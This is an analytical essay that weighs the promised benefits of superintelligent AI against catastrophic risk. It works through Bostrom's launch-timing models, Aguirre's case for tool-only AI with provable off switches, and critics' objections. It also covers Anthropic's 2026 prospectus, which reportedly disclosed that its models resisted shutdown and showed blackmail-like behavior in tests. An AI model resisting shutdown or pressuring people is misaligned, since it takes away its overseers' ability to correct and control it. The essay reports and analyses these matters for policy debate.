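In *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, the philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha argues that there is no good reason to think a superintelligence would find a solution to problems like poverty and climate change. She says these problems last partly because solving them would require huge numbers of people to stop acting in their own short-term interest at the same time. A solution also has to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and arrive before it is too late. A machine with every intellectual ability at its maximum might need so much computing time that its answer came too late, while a more limited machine would be easier to build but might lack the abilities needed. She concludes that the hope of such a machine doesn't justify substantial risks now.

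In 2025 she doubted that fluency with language would lead to scientific creativity, but general-purpose models have since proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. Her point about agreement holds up better, because no one can make a government give up coal by proving a theorem. But technology sometimes makes agreement less necessary. Solar panels became roughly 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and many people who had no interest in the climate bought them to save money. Engineers achieved this without superintelligence, so the example also supports the people who want better tools.

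### Aguirre's line

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that nobody should build a system with all three. He considers a system with only one usually safe enough. AlphaGo, for example, beat the world's best Go players but could only play Go. In his view, a system with two is more useful and more dangerous, and its developers should have to manage it carefully. An example would be an "oracle" that answers hard questions in every field but never acts on its own.

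In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he claims that such tools can give people almost everything they want from AI. He admits that "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases" and calls this a real loss. He would accept the delay because a cure would do little for people whose society has collapsed, and because human scientists with good tools deserve to try first.

He also wants developers to guarantee that people will stay in control, by which he means giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other dangerous technologies. Developers could do this by proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as always letting a person shut it down. This looked very ambitious in March 2025 and looks less so now that AI writes long computer-checked proofs. But a proof covers only what someone has stated exactly, and it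 is much easier to state that the off switch works than that the system will never talk anyone out of using it.

### Whether general models can remain tools

The 2026 proofs are the best evidence against the claim that narrow AI is enough, because they came from general-purpose models. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) cites another proof, in which OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Three years earlier, the company had been pleased with its models' grade-school arithmetic. Mukunda says this trend explains why Altman expects so much of AI, but Mukunda thinks each discovery makes the next one harder.

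A defender who relies on the proofs has two difficulties. First, mathematics is far easier to check than medicine. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world, told Demsas that this is why she doubts its value in cancer research. Javorsky accepts that AI could greatly speed up mathematics and physics. Second, the models that found the proofs already exist and are not superintelligent. Their success shows that general ability is worth having, but not how much more of it anyone needs.

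They do make Aguirre's line harder to draw. He thinks tools are probably manageable "as long as they stay comparable in power" to the best systems of early 2025, but current models are far more powerful. An oracle is also easy to make partly autonomous by connecting it to a program that carries out its advice. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* borrows a deeper objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. A system that solves problems people can't solve must be free to choose what to look for, and might then choose goals that are bad for people.

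According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it is possible in theory to separate high ability from agency, and some researchers propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations without pursuing goals in the world. The paper nonetheless predicts that the systems with the most impact will be autonomous agents. That may well be right, since a company saves more money with a machine that does a job than with one that explains how to do it. But a forecast of what people will build does not show that medicine needs an autonomous system, and a government could still allow AI that only explains while forbidding AI that acts autonomously.

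### Later instead of never

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He spent several years trying to bring such minds about as fast as possible, until he realized that alignment would not happen automatically. He considers "now or never" a false choice, because people can have the same future later, once they know how to build such minds safely.

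He answers the objection that people will die because of delay by arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would kill the patients it was supposed to save. He would rather help them through ordinary medical research, narrow AI, and brain preservation, which he hopes will let doctors revive people one day.

The strength of Yudkowsky's answer depends on how likely disaster is. If it is nearly certain, patients gain almost nothing from haste. If the risk is 10 percent, they have a 90 percent chance of avoiding it, and someone with a month to live might reasonably accept those odds for himself, but he would also be accepting them for his children and for strangers. Yudkowsky notes that, as far as he knows, nobody has asked dying people whether they want that.

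Brain preservation is the weakest of Yudkowsky's alternatives. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, or shown that the methods preserve whatever makes a person who they are. He expects revival to come from the sort of AI that could offer immortality, so the plan works only if people eventually build something like superintelligence. It is therefore a reason to delay superintelligence, but it wouldn't help anyone under a permanent ban.

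Aguirre also argues for waiting. He says that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, but that they may lose everything if they rush. "Almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime. Harris says that accelerationists call them the "invisible graveyard", and their deaths are a real harm of delay. But only deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, and that slower methods would not, count against delay. For example, a woman's death from cancer next spring does not count against it if any new drug would need several years of trials.

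### Whether a pause would end, and who would keep it

A pause could also last much longer than anyone intended, though some have been short. In 1974 biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed within about a year under safety rules agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California. Golden rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, took far longer. Scientists announced it around 2000, the Philippines approved it for farmers in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The biologists had a fairly clear idea of what would let them start again. Aguirre's condition, a guarantee of safety, is much harder to satisfy, and a regulator could keep the ban in place indefinitely if it never received a convincing guarantee.

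Current proposals are often narrower than a ban. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a debate over whether to slow or pause AI progress to stop systems from improving themselves at a runaway pace. Smith doubts that this is the right debate. But a limit on self-improvement would at least let hospitals keep using the tools they have.

The opposite worry is that a pause would collapse, or that careful countries would keep it while others pulled ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it without agreeing to slow down. A country that made that progress first might dominate all the others.

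That is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to a joint agreement that each side can check. It also assumes that there is a race to lose. The same paper finds that China doesn't yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and warns that trying to get there first could lower safety standards. If so, the race increases the risk that the benefits are supposed to excuse. Aguirre says the United States and China would be racing to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first". However, China's plans could change, and an American pause might change them.

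The fear that rivals will break any pause and the fear that a pause will become permanent tend to weaken each other. If the rewards of superintelligence are so tempting that rivals will break any pause, they will probably also keep a pause from becoming permanent. A pause is likely to become permanent only if some authority can enforce it everywhere, and such an authority could also stop rivals from pulling ahead.

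### Which benefits need which AI

The answer varies by promise. Roytburg quotes the scientist Trey Ideker, who thinks AI and big data can "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years but says AI alone won't solve it. His forecast doesn't depend on superintelligence or include a cure. The table gives a rough judgment for each of the main promises.

| Promised benefit | What it would probably need | How sure anyone can be |
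| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer screening with less work for radiologists | Present narrow systems | Very sure, though the effect on deaths is unknown |
| Better drugs for known targets | Present systems and ordinary trials | Fairly sure |
| Far fewer deaths from cancer | Better tools, more data and wider access to care; perhaps better general-purpose models | Moderately sure of progress, unsure how much |
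| A stable climate | Mostly existing technology and political agreement, with some help from AI | Fairly sure that superintelligence isn't necessary |
| Cures for most diseases within a decade | Far better general-purpose models at least, and much faster trials | Unsure |
| Material abundance | AI and robots that can do nearly all work, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence | Unsure |
| A lifespan of 150 years | Possibly superintelligence | Nobody knows |

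The second premise is most plausible for ageing, though of all the promises, the one about ageing has the least evidence behind it. Better screening and access to care won't keep a healthy 80-year-old alive until 2080. Doing that, if it is possible at all, might require a superintelligence that arrives soon.

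## Weighing the deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

Even if only superintelligence could greatly lengthen life, its defenders would still have to show that this hope justifies the risk of killing everyone. Bostrom (2026), who became known partly for warning about human extinction, makes the most careful attempt in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He now argues that people alive today would often do well to accept a high risk of extinction.

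### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by declining to play roulette, but people will still be at risk of dying if superintelligence isn't built. He compares the choice to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small risk of death each day. The operation could kill him, but if it works he gains many years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying in the meantime.

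About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Both sentences can be true, but they describe different events. Ordinarily, people die one after another and their children outlive them, whereas a catastrophe would leave nobody alive. Bostrom can treat the two as comparable because he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who might be created, for later work. He also sets aside "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

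### From 40 years to 1,400

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

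(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 percent.

The general formula allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so launching is worthwhile when

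x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

| Years left after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Well-known estimates of the danger are lower than nearly all of these limits, so anyone who accepted the simple model and these estimates would launch today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) says that median forecasts often put the chance of human extinction at around 5 percent.

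### When to launch

Most people who want to slow down would accept superintelligence later, so Bostrom's next model asks how long to wait. Suppose a launch today would carry a risk p₀, and safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fraction g every year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

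The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest when the launch comes at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting is not worthwhile. The waiting times below are Bostrom's. The last column follows from his formula and gives the risk, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), at which to stop waiting.

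| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Stop waiting at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Bostrom emphasizes that most of the waits are short. The last column is more disturbing, because with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and safety progress of 1 percent a year, the best time to launch is now. When safety research is going badly, a year's delay removes little risk, while about 2.5 percent of people die in that year. So the worse the research goes, the more risk it makes sense to accept.

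The averages also leave out a conflict between people's interests. If progress is 10 percent a year, the same formula implies that someone with 8 years left should want a launch once the risk falls to 54 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom recognizes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from haste, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait.

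He rejects the opposite view, that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. In the study, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

### Discounting and diminishing returns

Economists often give a benefit less weight the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life that Bostrom assumes success would bring are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years a person would otherwise have are worth about 18. Success then multiplies the value of a person's future by 1.8 instead of 35. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

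Bostrom also allows that people may value their thousandth extra year less than their first. He observes that few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately. He represents this caution with a standard utility function, x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is a person's total of discounted, quality-weighted years and a higher γ means more caution. His middle value for γ, 0.26, comes from studies of how people value length of life. Without discounting, that much caution would lower the limit only from 97 percent to 93.

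The table shows his waiting times as he adds these features one by one.

| Model | Risk 20%, cut 10% a year | Risk 50%, cut 10% a year | Risk 50%, cut 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| With 3 percent discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| And life twice as good after success | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| And diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

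He concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair for the middle column, where the wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. In the last column, however, the wait goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero. Those swings come only from changing how much people care about the distant future and how good it would be, and nobody can settle either by studying AI.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

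Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help them. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about the first four months and 25 percent for the following year, then much more slowly. It therefore makes sense to pause when AGI is ready but not yet widely used, in most cases for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast progress to AGI followed by slow deployment.

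In one scenario, AGI is five years away, launching it today would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and safety improves by 10 percent a year until AGI arrives. The best pause between building AGI and launching it is then 3.6 months. But if people could also speed up the work before AGI, the best plan would be to build it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by four years. By Bostrom's formulas, this raises the risk at launch from 8.2 percent to about 10.5 percent, which adds roughly 180 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. At today's rate, about 250 million people die in four years. Hurrying therefore leads to fewer expected deaths, provided that people stop dying almost as soon as the launch succeeds and the calculation ignores the future generations that extinction would prevent.

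The 70 percent is an assumption. If the burst of safety progress never came, a world that had hurried to AGI would have given up years of research for little in return. Bostrom partly addresses this with a model in which people don't know the risk and test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. The tests in his model are good at spotting a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

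He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he judges that the leader is only a few months ahead and that nobody can tell who it is. A government ban could last longer, though he fears it might push the work into the military. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress dangerously fast afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the pace of a single laboratory, also allows for the extra computing power the laboratory would have after waiting. In that model, the drawback of a pause is the danger from systems the laboratory has already built, so the case for limiting a pause doesn't depend on curing disease.

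### Where the charge of inflation bites

All of these results assume that a successful launch delivers the long life. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even at a high risk. The limit falls if superintelligence is safe but probably can't stop ageing, and a critic who thinks the promises are inflated will want to know by how much.

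The following calculation is not Bostrom's, though it uses his figures. Let p now stand for the chance that a safe launch really brings 1,400 years, and suppose that otherwise people keep their 40. Expected life after success is then 1,400p + 40(1 − p), and launching is worthwhile when

x < 1 − 40 / (1,400p + 40(1 − p))

| Chance p of the 1,400 years | Highest tolerable risk | With 3 percent discounting |
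| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, the argument withstands a great deal of scepticism, because the prize is so large that even a small chance of it can justify a large risk. If the promise of long life were 90 percent likely to be false, the tolerable risk would still be 77 percent. Even a 1 percent chance that the promise is true would justify a risk at the top of Amodei's range.

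With modest discounting of the future, a much smaller exaggeration of the promise is enough to change the conclusion. At a 10 percent chance of the long life, the tolerable risk is 7 percent, which is below Bengio's estimate and all of Amodei's range. A person who discounts the future therefore has to know whether the promise is inflated before deciding. No one has yet slowed human ageing enough to test it, so an honest estimate of the chance of the long life could be almost anything.

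Slow trials make little difference in this model. Without discounting, the 97 percent limit would fall only to about 96 percent if people kept dying at today's rate for ten years after a successful launch while doctors tested the new treatments. Showing that the cures may never come would therefore weaken the model much more than showing that they will come late.

The same formula covers unequal access if p is the share of people who get the treatment. If one person in ten got it, average life expectancy would still justify a 77 percent risk, although nine in ten people would risk their lives without getting the treatment.

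A defender could also drop the promise of longer life and rely on abundance alone. If success made life twice as good but no longer, the highest justifiable risk of catastrophe would be 50 percent. But this promise must also be weighted by its probability, and a 10 percent chance of doubling the quality of life would justify a risk of only about 9 percent.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility.

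If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, another doubling is always worth some risk. But if each doubling adds half as much as the one before, all future doublings together, however many there are, can add at most twice as much as the first. People who are already comfortable would then gain little from continued growth compared with what they would lose by dying, so the planner should switch the machine off early.

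Jones also found that the planner should tolerate far more risk in total if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does, because each gives a person new time to enjoy what he has. This helps explain why defenders talk so much about cures. If Jones is right, great wealth by itself may justify very little risk to people in rich countries, and the argument depends on the medical promises being true. People in poor countries have more to gain from income alone.

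### People who do not exist yet

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations, which Bostrom himself did much to make philosophers care about. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay defending faster AI development, traces the opposing case to his *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

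Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait before launch in Bostrom's basic model. One LessWrong commenter reran the model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grew to at least four years.

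If only the survival of humanity counts, individual deaths are no longer a reason to hurry, and the only danger in waiting is that something else ends humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 percent a year and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the risk at which to stop waiting falls from 19 percent to just under 1 percent. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish actors should accept more risk, which means they might use better safety techniques to launch sooner and leave humanity no safer.

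Bostrom replied to his critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments care much more about their present citizens than about all the people who might live in the future. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A defender of Bostrom objected that if every possible future person counts, they outnumber the eight billion people alive today by so much that the interests of the living barely affect the result.

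These arguments leave a wide middle ground. A parent can care about future grandchildren without giving equal weight to trillions of strangers, and by the commenter's calculation, even modest concern for future people is enough to lengthen the justified delay from months to years.

### What people want

In the same discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom counts years of life and leaves out most of what people value, including their children's happiness, the world's survival and perhaps living in a world they can understand. Kulveit thought the surgery analogy had quietly replaced the patient's wishes with a planner's judgment.

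Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision and that his own analysis could inform it. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but said that concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI could help people understand the world, and conceded that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

Häggström thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he's right, people may value 1,400 more years barely more than 40, or they may care about something besides their own lifespan, such as humanity going on without them. The second explanation seems more likely, though some might also refuse because they're attached to life as they know it. Häggström considers the reply that people are confused about their true interests, and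 calls it a kind of paternalism he can't support when it means accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

Another commenter based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model gives Bostrom's gamble the same score as a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that deal horrible. The commenter argued that the gamble is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive, while the survivors of the deal could have descendants.

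Bostrom answered that he never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that going ahead raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. It leaves out fairness and diminishing returns, so he went on to build other models. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that the certain deal leads to very unequal lives.

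The answer is right about the simple model, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The commenter pointed out that the timing model also gives high figures. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under that model is when the risk is still 32 percent. The paper's abstract also includes the claim that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which sounds very much like a claim about what is acceptable.

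The model also counts a failed launch as zero further years of life, so no outcome in it can be worse than death. A commenter suggested that a company or government might align superintelligence with its own wishes and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, the tolerable risk is lower than any of the tables show.

### Other ways to live longer

If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, people would have less reason to risk building superintelligence soon. Bostrom agrees. He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might be sensible to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit.

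A commenter complained that Bostrom models the rate of safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far. He thinks there is at least a decent chance that existing methods can preserve a brain well enough for later revival, yet hardly anyone signs up. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

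The missing estimate matters for the second premise. Suppose safe superintelligence had a 20 percent chance of giving people alive today 1,400 years of life. If nothing else could do the same, Bostrom's reasoning would justify a risk of catastrophe of up to 87 percent. If medicine without superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of doing it, the highest justifiable risk would fall to 44 percent. A 10 percent chance is probably too generous, but anyone who is optimistic about what AI tools can do for medicine should be more willing to wait for superintelligence.

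### A respectable excuse

Häggström mainly objects to how people will use the paper. He calls the passage in which Bostrom restricts himself to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If someone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a scholar is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, especially when he believes the postponed work might come too late. He is also angry that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and dreads the paper's effect on policymakers and Amodei.

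Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His defence of the method is also reasonable, since philosophers routinely follow one assumption to see where it leads, and he had spent years doing so for the impersonal view. But when Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a post on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduced only the paper's abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not the disclaimer about policy.

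The advice is also easy to follow selectively. A company that wants to build AGI quickly can cite "swift to harbor" today, but it doesn't have to act on "slow to berth" until it has a system worth billions and rivals a few months behind. Bostrom's calculations justify the haste partly by the pause that is supposed to follow, so a company that doesn't expect to pause can't rely on his conclusion.

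Bostrom's paper provides little evidence about the companies' motives. The race was well under way before he published it, so his calculations can't be the reason the companies entered it. Executives could still come to cite the calculations as their reason. By the standard for rationalization, the test would then be whether those executives would slow down if the calculations favored delay. With a 3 percent discount rate and a one in ten chance of the promised lifespan, the calculations do favor delay for anyone who shares Amodei's estimate of the risk.

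## Who profits and who bears the risk

Bostrom's calculations use the life expectancy of an average person, but a few companies decide whether to build superintelligence, and the people who run them would receive far more of the rewards than anyone else. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. For example, a factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves money while polluting the water of people downstream. Critics accuse AI companies of similarly profiting while exposing other people to catastrophic risk.

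### The company's limit and the world's

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a new AI system. If all goes well, the company gains $100 billion and everyone else gains $900 billion. If the system causes a disaster that humanity survives, such as a long collapse of banks and power grids, the company goes bankrupt and everyone else loses $49 trillion. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

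The company stands to gain $100 billion if the release goes well and to lose $1 trillion if it ends in disaster. It breaks even when (1 − x) × 100 = x × 1,000, where x is the probability of disaster, so it will accept a risk of up to 9.1 percent. The world stands to gain $1 trillion or lose $50 trillion, so it should accept a risk of only about 2 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the company expects to gain $45 billion from the release, and the world expects to lose $1.55 trillion.

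| Who decides | Gain if all goes well | Loss in a disaster | Highest tolerable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company that keeps 10% of the gain | $100 billion | $1 trillion | 9.1% |
| Company that keeps 2% of the gain | $20 billion | $1 trillion | 2.0% |
| The world | $1 trillion | $50 trillion | 2.0% |
| The world, if the disaster is ten times as large | $1 trillion | $500 trillion | 0.2% |

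The first company takes too much risk because it gets 10 percent of the gain but bears only 2 percent of the loss. A defender can answer that inventors usually keep much less than 10 percent. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2 percent of the value they created. A company that kept 2 percent of the gain and bore 2 percent of the loss would make the same choice as the world would, so an externality alone doesn't prove that a company takes too much risk.

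This defence fails for the largest disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its limit stays at 2 percent even when the damage grows tenfold and the world's limit falls to 0.2 percent. Insurance might narrow the gap, because an insurer would charge more for a more dangerous system. But Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

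### Builders would die too

The builders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, but they have more to gain from taking the chance. If each person's remaining life is worth 100 points and success would bring everyone cures and cheaper goods worth 5 points, an ordinary person should accept a risk of at most 5/105, or 4.8 percent. For a founder who would get another 45 points from wealth, fame and power, the limit is 50/150, or 33 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, which is within Amodei's range, the founder can expect a net gain of 27.5 points, while everyone else can expect a net loss of 10.75 points each. Across eight billion people, that loss is equivalent to about 860 million lives.

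The 45 points are the weak part of this example. Extra money does little for someone who is already rich, and few people would accept a 15 percent chance that they and their children would die in order to turn $1 billion into $20 billion. Some of the builders also say they take the danger seriously. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to The State of AI, a website about the industry, he put the chance above 10 percent within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Profit alone doesn't explain well why someone with those beliefs stays.

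The desire for glory explains more of the hurry. A patient benefits equally from a cancer drug whoever discovers it, but a founder who wants to be remembered for it gains only if his own company discovers it first. This gives him a reason to hurry that the patient doesn't share, since the patient would be just as happy if a more careful rival finished at the same time.

Competition can keep people in the race even if they want neither money nor glory. Suppose a founder thinks the risk of extinction will be 20 percent if he leaves and 18 percent if he stays, because his company is more careful than the others and can influence them. By his own estimate, staying saves 160 million expected lives, and he needs no promise of a cure to justify it. But if his presence also makes his rivals hurry and raises the risk by three points, to 21 percent, staying leads to 80 million more expected deaths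 than leaving. He is badly placed to judge whether it does. Every founder can also believe that his company is more careful than the average of its rivals, although they can't all be right.

People who find the risk unacceptable tend to leave AI companies. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit in September, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". Each such departure raises the share of remaining staff who think the work should go on.

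### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in the autumn of 2026. Within four weeks, its leaders told investors that advanced AI might be catastrophic and that it would end four of the most common kinds of illness.

In August the company was trying to reassure investors by promising to push harder into health care and biology, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026). Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers between digital health companies, told Bettelheim that the industry's move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" as well as a new source of revenue.

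| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic or its leaders said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Risk section of the prospectus | Without proper safeguards, advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| 26 October | Founders' letter to investors | AI will speed up medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's and other diseases |
| 10 November | Video for investors | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past" in under a decade |
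| 19 November | Amodei's remarks on the first day of trading | "At this point, all we have are early results" |

In its prospectus, Anthropic attributed the warning about existential risk to concerns raised by researchers, regulators and others, including people inside the company. It said the danger was greatest if people misused or weaponized AI systems or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes the whole sentence and points out that people who call the warning a confession leave out these conditions. In the same part of the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to resist shutdown in tests and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail".

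American securities law required Anthropic to tell buyers of its shares about such risks. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, writes that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the risks Anthropic's products pose to everyone else. He proposes that the company also publish a "Public Risk Statement".

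In the video, a business presentation of about 42 minutes, Amodei left out the word "potentially", which the letter had used. He also said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", and that society would trust the company that got the risks right. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes both the letter and the video.

### The critics' replies

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Topol agreed, though he described himself as "very optimistic about the impact of AI for improving health". His reply counts for more than most because he would like the forecast to be true. Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, wrote more mildly that it "would be amazing" but was "not likely", because biologists still know so little and new drugs need randomized trials in people. He expected "steady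 and incremental" progress. Ricks has interests on both sides, since his company sells drugs for some of these diseases and is investing heavily in AI.

Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, collects these replies and goes much further, comparing Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. The comparison is unfair in one important way, because Holmes lied about what her machine could already do, whereas Amodei made a forecast and introduced it with "I think". He has made similar forecasts in public since 2024, so he didn't invent the promise to sell shares.

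He did drop some of its conditions. In his 2024 essay he mentioned the slow trials that make ten years so implausible, and he mentioned them again on the day trading began, saying that "experiments and clinical trials will still take time". Investors who saw only the best-known part of the video didn't hear that. An American law protects many companies' forecasts from lawsuits, but it excludes a company's first public share sale. A buyer who sued over an opinion like this one would still generally have to show that Amodei didn't believe it, or that he made it misleading by leaving out facts. Critics have produced no evidence that he didn't believe it.

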